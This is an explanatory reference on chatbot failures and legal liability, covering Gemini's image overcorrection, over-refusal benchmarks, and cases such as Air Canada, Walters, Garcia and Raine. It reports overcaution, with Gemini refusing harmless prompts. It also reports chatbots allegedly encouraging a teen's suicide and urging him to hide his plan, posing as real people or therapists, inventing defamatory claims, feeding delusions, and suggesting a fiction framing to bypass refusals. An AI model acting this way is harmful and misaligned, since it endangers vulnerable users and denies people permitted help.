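Tessa had been through more testing than most chatbots. Academic researchers had written its replies in advance and tested it in a randomised trial with about 700 women. But Cass, the company that ran the software, later added a generative AI feature to answer questions. NEDA said it had not approved the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract allowed it. The trial had tested only the scripted version, so its results were little evidence of how the version Maxwell used would behave.

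The charity's name was on the product, so NEDA took most of the criticism, although it had neither trained a model nor added the feature. *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of real chatbot failures, suggests that this is typical. Reputational damage was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of its cases. The consequences were severe in about a fifth of those cases, and the deployer often took the system offline, as NEDA did. Legal liability was the main harm in just over 10%. The collection includes only failures that became public, which inflates the share for reputation, and most of those failures happened before courts had ruled much on deployers' liability, an issue that came up in 2024 over Air Canada's chatbot.

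### Gemini's images of people

Google's next scandal came from an attempt to avoid offence. In February 2024 it added image generation to its chatbot and renamed the chatbot Gemini. Image models trained on pictures from the web tend to reproduce stereotypes, for instance by drawing nearly every doctor as a white man, so Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Users soon found that it did this even when the result was historically inaccurate. When asked for German soldiers of 1943, it drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. It made similar errors with America's founders and popes, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people.

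Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. He said the model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. Pichai told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes, including better red teaming. Google had hoped to restore the feature within weeks, but began to do so only in late August.

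Alphabet's shares fell about 4.4% on Monday 26 February, cutting its value by roughly $90 billion. The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.4% that day, so the wider market explains little of the fall. The timing is odd because the images had been in the news since the middle of the previous week, and the shares had not dropped sharply when Google announced the pause. Investors may have needed the weekend to decide that the affair reflected badly on Google's management, or they may have reacted to something else. By late April, after strong quarterly results, Alphabet was worth more than $2 trillion, well above its value before the scandal.

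### Measuring over-refusal

Raghavan's second point described over-refusal. Tests that contain only harmful requests can't detect it. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

*XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tests for overcorrection by pairing safe prompts with unsafe ones that look similar. For example, it pairs a question about where to buy a can of coke with one about where to buy a gram. It measures the share of its 250 safe prompts that a model refuses and the share of its 200 unsafe prompts that the model answers. A model that reacts to alarming words will do badly on at least one of these measures. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its standard system prompt and 14% without it, so a few sentences of instructions caused much of the caution.

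Larger tests have since shown how hard it is to make models refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn harmful requests into 80,000 harmless prompts that still sounded suspicious. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). *FalseReject* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that over-refusal persisted in 29 leading models, but that further training on suitable examples reduced it substantially without making the models less safe.

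Developers' own figures look much better. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused 0.07% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.45% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier. These rates are not comparable with those from *OR-Bench*, which deliberately used prompts likely to confuse models, but they suggest that over-refusal had become rare in more ordinary requests.

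OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5, released in August 2025. This training method rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer safe. Earlier training had taught the model to either comply or refuse, based mostly on the wording of the request. Under the new method, a model can explain a chemical hazard in general terms and leave out instructions that would help someone exploit it.

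Over-refusal can be expensive because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. The invented chatbot from the start of this reference has 10 million conversations and 10 harmful outputs a day, and each harmful output costs the developer $5,000 on average. A stricter filter that halved the harmful outputs would save $25,000 a day. If it also blocked one harmless request in every 1,000 conversations, it would turn away 10,000 requests a day, so the developer would gain only if each refusal cost less than $2.50 in lost business. If the developer had to pay for the full $20,000 of damage that each harmful output does to people, that limit would rise to $10. Neither figure includes the harm to users who needed the answer, such as a parent asking what to do about a child who has swallowed pills.

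### The federal order on ideological bias

The US government added a financial risk for developers that overcorrect. On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, clearly a reference to Gemini.

The order required federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a developer should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Critics argued that the order was itself partisan because it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models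 must not favour. If an agency cancels a contract because the supplier broke these rules, the supplier may have to pay for the system's removal.

Nine days before the order, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so developers had a financial reason to comply. But the order covers only what the government buys, and it lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and test results. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 also relied heavily on documentation. A developer could therefore satisfy the order without retraining a model, or could give federal customers a different system prompt from everyone else.

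Developers that loosen their rules to avoid accusations of bias also take a risk. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Days later, about two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok praised Hitler.

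## 2024 to 2025: courts begin to decide who answers for a chatbot's words

Bad press and lost contracts cost a developer money but do not compensate people its chatbot has misled or injured. Those people need a settlement or a judgment, and until 2024 courts had barely begun to decide who must pay.

One of the first rulings was *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's employees later told him that the airline did not accept such applications. He took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and the tribunal ruled in his favour.

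Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member deciding the case, thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Daily Hive's *Air Canada ordered to pay customer after airline's chatbot misguided him* quotes his reply that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. As the law firm Lerners explains, this meant that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, it carelessly gave him wrong information, and he lost money by relying on it. The airline had to pay him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with fees and interest.

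The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to dispute. A chatbot has no money, so a customer who could blame only the chatbot would recover nothing. Moffatt did not sue the chatbot's developer, and Rivers had no reason to consider how a deployer and developer should share such a loss.

In the United States, the defendant in a case like this has more possible defenses. It may claim immunity under Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It may argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. If the plaintiff relies on product liability, the defendant may reply that a chatbot is a service, not a product. A plaintiff who overcomes these defenses must still prove the usual elements of a claim, such as carelessness or a defect, causation and harm.

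### Section 230 and text that a chatbot composes

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". As Reason explains, someone defamed on Facebook can sue the user who wrote the post but not Meta. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. ChatGPT composes its own sentences, so OpenAI would struggle to show that they came from another provider. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, thinks it does not cover content that a service helps to create. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during a hearing that the law would not protect chatbots.

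An older case about a flat-sharing website supports the same conclusion, since a language model contributes far more to its output than the site's drop-down menu did. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* describes how Roommates.com lost its immunity because it used the menu to make users disclose protected characteristics, such as their sex. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the site had taken an active part in creating discriminatory content.

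A developer could still argue that its model only recombines other people's writing at a user's request, much as a search engine does. This argument is most plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page or repeats a user's words, and least plausible when it invents an accusation. Character.AI, the companion chatbot company, did not raise Section 230 when a bereaved mother sued it in Florida. One interviewee told Fortune (2025) that the company was in effect recognising that the defence was probably not valid for chatbots. The company may also have had a tactical reason, since disowning a chatbot's words weakens any claim that they express the developer's own choices.

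The rulings so far concern narrower uses of generative AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a 2024 decision by a California federal court that X, formerly Twitter, could use generative AI to moderate users' posts without losing immunity under Section 230. In two cases against Meta, the same court found that a company might be liable for advertisements it improves or rewrites with the technology. As of early December 2026, no US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot composes.

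A developer whose Section 230 defence fails may have to wait to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that Meta could not appeal immediately after a trial judge refused it immunity. Cope (2026) objected in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services would now have to fight long, expensive lawsuits before they could appeal. Massachusetts' highest court also rejected a Section 230 argument from Meta and let a suit over Instagram's design features proceed (Crowell & Moring, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). Instagram mostly shows posts that other people have made, so a company whose software writes the messages has less claim to immunity than Meta did.

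### Warnings and fault in Walters v. OpenAI

Even without immunity, OpenAI won the first major US defamation case over a chatbot. Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary that accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025), but Walters still sued OpenAI in Georgia.

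Judge Tracie Cason ended the case in May 2025 by summary judgment, which allows a judge to decide a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. She gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own.

She held first that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, knew from experience that it made things up, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. OpenAI had relied heavily on its warnings and terms of use, which AEI, a Washington think tank, called the "we-warned-you" argument. Walters argued that the warnings counted against the company, saying it was hard to imagine a defendant more aware that it was circulating false information, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*.

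Cason's second reason was that Walters had not shown fault. A private person suing for defamation usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent facts. Cason rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took, and because Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, LLC* (2025) explains that this required clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI knew the statements were false or was aware that they probably were. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its work to reduce errors, and Walters called nobody to contradict him.

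Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damage, and he could not claim punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Goldman thinks the case is too weak to offer much guidance. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, because a company of its size largely sets them. The decision still gives developers a reason to work on accuracy before release and keep records of that work, since the records may later persuade a judge that they took care. It also rewards them for displaying warnings, which cost almost nothing.

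Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that warnings will count for as much as people come to trust chatbots more and rely on them at work. A German court has already been stricter, treating Google's AI summaries as the company's own content. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that the Regional Court of Munich had temporarily barred Google from spreading false claims linking two publishers to scams. German law differs from Georgia's, and a summary at the top of a search page reaches many people who, unlike Riehl, have no reason to doubt it.

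A notice that answers may be inaccurate also offers little protection against some kinds of injury. For example, it does not warn a lonely child about the danger of becoming attached to a chatbot.

### Liability for a defective product

Cason refused to hold OpenAI liable for every error regardless of care, but people injured by a dangerous product can often sue on roughly that basis. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff who proves that a defect in the product caused the injury does not have to prove that the company was careless.

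Plaintiffs suing over chatbots mostly allege a design defect, a flaw in the design of a whole product line. US courts use two tests for design defects. One is the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. A parent who downloads an app rated for 12-year-olds would not expect it to hold sexual conversations with a child. But ordinary users have only vague expectations about how a model should respond when someone's mood worsens over months of conversation, so the test is less useful to a jury in such cases.

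Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the danger of a design against its benefits, and the plaintiff must usually identify a feasible safer design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion app could interrupt conversations in which a user seems suicidal. This safeguard would cost $4 million a year and prevent three serious injuries, each valued at $5 million. Leaving it out looks like a defect, because the developer could have prevented $15 million of harm for $4 million. But if the safeguard also interrupted a million harmless conversations, and each interruption cost the user $12, its full cost would be $16 million and the developer would win. Juries seldom calculate this precisely, but a developer can argue in its defence that a safeguard would cause too much over-refusal, so test results on over-refusal could matter in court.

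A plaintiff might find a safer design in a rival's product or in safeguards that the developer added after the injury. Federal courts do not accept later improvements as proof of a defect, because that could discourage companies from making them. But if the developer disputes that a safeguard was feasible, courts can accept the later improvements as evidence that it was.

The test depends on the state. Florida's Supreme Court endorsed the consumer expectations test in 2015 and declined to require plaintiffs to prove an alternative design. California lets plaintiffs use either test, and once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. That rule may help the plaintiffs in twelve suits over ChatGPT that a San Francisco court began to coordinate in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court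 Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, but US judges have to apply rules that earlier judges developed for cars, water heaters and chairs.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies: the allegations

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. That October she sued Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The court's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) summarises her allegations, which never went to trial.

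According to Garcia, Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children 12 and over. He talked mostly to chatbots that imitated characters from the *Game of Thrones* series. Some conversations were sexual, and one chatbot asked him to stay faithful to it. Another presented itself as a licensed therapist. She alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He became withdrawn, quit his basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media for his difficulties.

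The boy's parents confiscated his phone five days before his death. He found it and told the chatbot that he could come home to her right then, and the chatbot urged him to do so. He killed himself moments later. The chatbot's last reply could be read as part of the story they had been writing together. At a trial, the jury would have had to decide whether the developer should have foreseen that a distressed boy might not read it as fiction.

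Garcia also based part of her case on the company's origins. In 2021, Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, LaMDA, citing its safety and fairness policies. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas set up their own company to get around Google's safety rules while protecting Google's brand. In August 2024, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model and brought both men back to Google. Garcia argued that the defendants had known the risks, in part because of internal warnings at Google that people might read too much into a chatbot's words.

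### The ruling on speech

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit, mainly on First Amendment grounds. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* describes the company's two main arguments. The first is that courts have repeatedly rejected negligence and product claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second is that an order forcing the company to change its chatbots would violate its users' right to receive speech. Judges have indeed refused to treat the ideas in violent video games or Dungeons & Dragons books as defective products, and few people would want publishers to pay whenever a novel disturbs a vulnerable reader.

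In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment rights, just as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers. But those rights mattered only if the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were similar. Conway cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech.

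Critics quickly attacked the ruling. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that it was wrong. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticised Conway's analysis as cursory. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* emphasised the words "at this stage".

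The critics have a point, because people read a chatbot's answers for their ideas, whoever or whatever wrote them. The day before Conway signed her order, Cason had protected OpenAI in Walters by applying the actual malice standard, a First Amendment rule about speech. But Walters also shows that a court can apply free-speech rules to a chatbot and still examine what the developer did. People can be held liable for speech, as in defamation and fraud cases.

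AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* argues that if the First Amendment protects chatbot output, most negligence and similar claims would probably fail unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement. The appeals courts do not seem to have settled whether chatbot output is protected.

### The ruling on design, duty and Google

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product. Courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida trial judge had ruled in 2022 that Lyft's ride-hailing app was one, in a suit alleging that the app had distracted a driver. Conway decided that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

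Garcia could therefore pursue complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters seem human. An age check is clearly part of an app's design. The human mannerisms are harder to classify because they appeared largely in the characters' text, as stammers and sounds such as "Uhm". A later court might call these mannerisms protected expression. Developers may find it easiest to reduce this kind of liability by adding age checks, parental controls and reporting tools, which leave the model unchanged.

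In response to the negligence claims, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore no duty to prevent his suicide. Conway agreed that they had never taken custody of him, the usual source of such a duty. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk they can control, and Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the app's dangers when they released it. Conway let Garcia proceed with her claim that they had failed to warn parents. Conway also let a deception claim proceed, because Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed it. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was not directed at Garcia.

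Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. One of Garcia's two theories of Google's liability was that it had supplied a component of the app. She alleged that engineers at Google had first built the underlying model and that Google had helped integrate its technology into the app. Conway said that Character Technologies' use of technology Google had made public would not have been enough to support this theory, but Garcia had alleged more than that.

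The other theory, that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, required actual knowledge and substantial help. Conway found both plausible on the facts alleged, because Google's staff had studied the dangers of its models and Google had provided computing services tailored to the startup. In an earlier Supreme Court case, Twitter had avoided liability for helping terrorists because the terrorists used the same service as everyone else. If other judges follow Conway, a large technology company that funds and equips a risky startup may have to consider the startup's safety record as well as its own.

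### What the ruling established, and the settlement

When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draw reasonable inferences in her favour, and ask whether the law would then give her a remedy. By denying most of the motion, Conway decided that Garcia's claims were plausible enough to continue. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. She also did not rule that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment, and she could have changed her view after seeing evidence. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

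A plaintiff may need little for a claim to continue at this stage. Garcia argued that the sexual conversations broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16. Conway let that claim continue although both sides offered only bare assertions about whether the law applied.

Surviving the motion still gave Garcia considerable leverage, because the defendants faced the cost of handing over internal documents and questioning witnesses, then the risk of a jury trial over a child's death. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, without admitting liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement, and that the companies were also settling related cases brought by parents in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlement spared the companies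 a public trial and meant that no appeals court would review Conway's ruling in this case.

### User choice, terms of use and intervening causes

Developers can also argue that users shape the conversations that harm them. Character.AI let people write their own characters and choose a persona for themselves. Garcia responded that even characters written by users depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. The developer's argument is stronger against an adult who deliberately gets around a safeguard than against a child who uses the app as its designers intended. Even against that adult, it may only reduce the damages, because many states divide responsibility by each side's share of the fault.

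Terms of use can forbid dangerous requests, warn about errors and limit users' legal claims. They helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters, but they are a weaker defence when the user is a child. Garcia rejected any contract her son had made with Character.AI, as the law generally allows for minors. Terms are no defence against a claim by a stranger whom a user attacks, because the stranger never agreed to them.

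The hardest dispute is often about causation. Many things contribute to a suicide, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person liable for another's decision to die. Plaintiffs reply that the user's own act does not excuse a company that should have guarded against that very act. A developer that has trained its model to recognise suicidal users would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen encountering one. But the plaintiff would still have to show that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented the suicide, which is difficult when the person had other troubles.

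When a chatbot user commits a crime, the harm also depends on that user's choice. In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the gunman could have found the same facts in a library, it is hard to prove that ChatGPT made the attack possible. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that the chatbot encouraged the gunman or that OpenAI ignored signs of what he intended. One victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not excuse the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

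## 2025 to 2026: lawsuits over deaths, violence and medical advice

The chatbot in the Garcia case was a companion app built for role play. Since August 2025, a larger group of suits has targeted ChatGPT, a general assistant that several of the people involved first used for schoolwork. The plaintiffs blame it for suicides, delusions, killings and delayed medical treatment. As of early December 2026, no judge or jury appears to have ruled on OpenAI's liability in any of these cases, so most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the complaints.

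### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to MLex's *OpenAI*, they claim under both negligence and strict liability that ChatGPT's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. They are also suing for wrongful death and under California's Unfair Competition Law.

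The Raines allege that within a few months their son was telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave him helpline numbers, but they say it also discussed methods with him and offered to help him write a note. He could get past a refusal by saying he was working on a story, an excuse they say ChatGPT had suggested. When he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, the chatbot allegedly urged him not to. The complaint also alleges, according to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT replied that he did not owe them his survival.

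OpenAI's automatic classifier had been estimating how likely each of these messages was to involve self-harm. By the family's count, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

Scoring messages protects users only if the company also decides what should happen when a score exceeds a threshold. If the chatbot ended every conversation that scored above 50%, it would cut off novelists, students and people worried about a friend. A 90% threshold would interrupt far fewer of them and would still have given OpenAI 23 chances to respond to Adam. The company could also have counted flags across the account, since 20 in a week are much stronger evidence than one. The Raines can use the flags to argue that OpenAI could foresee the danger, although the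 flags don't show that any employee read the messages.

The family also blames a rushed launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, on 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event. The Raines allege that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. That week's tests reportedly covered catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons, so a longer schedule might not have revealed how the model would treat a suicidal teenager. More specifically, the Raines allege that OpenAI tested the model's handling of self-harm mostly with single questions. On the day the suit became public, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, much as Microsoft had found with Bing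 two years earlier.

In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege intentional misconduct, citing changes to the written rules OpenAI uses to shape its models. In 2022 these rules required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. By May 2024 they barred it from changing the subject or ending the conversation, and in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of prohibited content and instructed the model to take care instead. The family says Adam's use then grew from a few dozen messages a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the increase. OpenAI could also argue that a flat refusal may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. But a rule that keeps the conversation going is safe only if the model reliably responds appropriately.

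### OpenAI's answer

In court in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed any harm, at least in part, to his "misuse" of the product. Its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. They also warned users not to rely on ChatGPT's answers as their only source of truth and limited the company's liability.

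Manufacturers in California generally have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT. The workaround is better evidence for the company, unless the Raines can prove that the chatbot suggested it.

OpenAI's strongest argument is that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. It said the full chat history showed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to OpenAI, he had also told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that he was taking more of a medicine that made his depression worse. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act. He also said the company had no explanation for Adam's last hours.

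The family's figures and OpenAI's can both be right, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous help in between. The Raines counted 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made, but that total would include its attempts to dissuade him. A jury would have to read the conversations, which OpenAI filed under seal.

### Proceeding No. 5431

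Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes them as product liability actions. Relatives of four people who had died brought four of the suits, and living users brought the other three. In one, the parents of Zane Shamblin, 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, says that ChatGPT convinced him he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery.

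The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had also represented Megan Garcia, filed all seven. They asked the California courts to assign one judge to these cases and Raine. In their petition, they blamed the same features of ChatGPT in every case, including its memory for intimate details, its human mannerisms, its tendency to agree with users and its constant availability.

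Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) covers twelve cases, four of which arrived after the petition. It created Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Each family keeps its own claim, unlike in a class action, where a few plaintiffs represent everybody. A single judge manages the exchange of evidence and decides the legal questions the cases share.

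OpenAI supported the petition, and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases and barred new challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. The pause delayed the Raines, who had the oldest case. Coordination lets OpenAI produce its documents once and avoid contradictory rulings, but it also makes suing cheaper for the next family, because lawyers can share documents, expert witnesses and legal arguments.

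In June 2026 a mother sued, alleging that ChatGPT's design had led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). That summer a man with bipolar disorder alleged that the chatbot had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In October Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, both represented by Tech Justice Law (2026), alleged that months of manipulation had left them with psychosis, from which they are recovering. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

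Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on the main legal question, whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it "a software-based service" in its filings, a description that would take it outside strict product liability. National Law Review cites two 2023 rulings that took different approaches. A California judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta because Facebook seemed more like a service. A federal judge handling similar claims against social media companies examined each disputed feature separately instead of classifying whole platforms. The second approach would suit the families, who mostly object to particular features.

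A claim of defective design could also be harder to argue because nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences the plaintiffs complain about, and engineers usually can't trace a reply to a specific part of the model. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, making this point about generative AI in general, and suggests that the usual arguments about a safer alternative design may not fit. The families can avoid much of this difficulty by proposing safeguards outside the model, such as an age check or a rule that ends a conversation after repeated warnings, which don't require anyone to explain why the model produced a particular reply.

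### Violence and the duty to warn

A person attacked by a chatbot user has usually never dealt with the chatbot's developer. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that her heirs sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her.

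That suit is part of the coordinated proceeding, but a second one over the same deaths is in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because it overlapped with the state litigation, but he refused in April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he was not convinced the state proceedings would resolve every claim. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in two courts. The ruling did not address whether the allegations are true or would make the company liable.

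These heirs say that ChatGPT made a man more dangerous. In other cases, the plaintiffs also argue that OpenAI should have warned somebody. Under the traditional American rule, nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person's crime unless a special relationship creates a duty. California's best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Legislators later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

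Users confide in ChatGPT, and although OpenAI is not a therapist, it can read their messages and close their accounts. It had also voluntarily begun checking for threats. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers examine conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that it may tell the police if they find an imminent threat. Courts sometimes hold that a company that undertakes to protect people must do so with reasonable care, even if it had no duty to protect them. But the company is usually liable only if its carelessness increased the danger or somebody relied on its protection, and strangers who didn't know about OpenAI's reviewers can't easily show that they relied on them.

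Law360 reported that OpenAI, in the Florida State University litigation, argued it could not have known the gunman's plans. That is a good defence if it is true, because even a therapist has no duty to warn about a threat that no reasonable therapist would have noticed. The plaintiffs have the chat records, so the argument's success may depend on whether the gunman's questions revealed his intentions at the time or only seem to in hindsight.

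The suits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make a stronger case for a duty to act, because OpenAI had already noticed the shooter's account. It closed the account in June 2025, before the attack on 10 February 2026. It considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible threat. Seven families sued in federal court in San Francisco in April. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that they also allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous.

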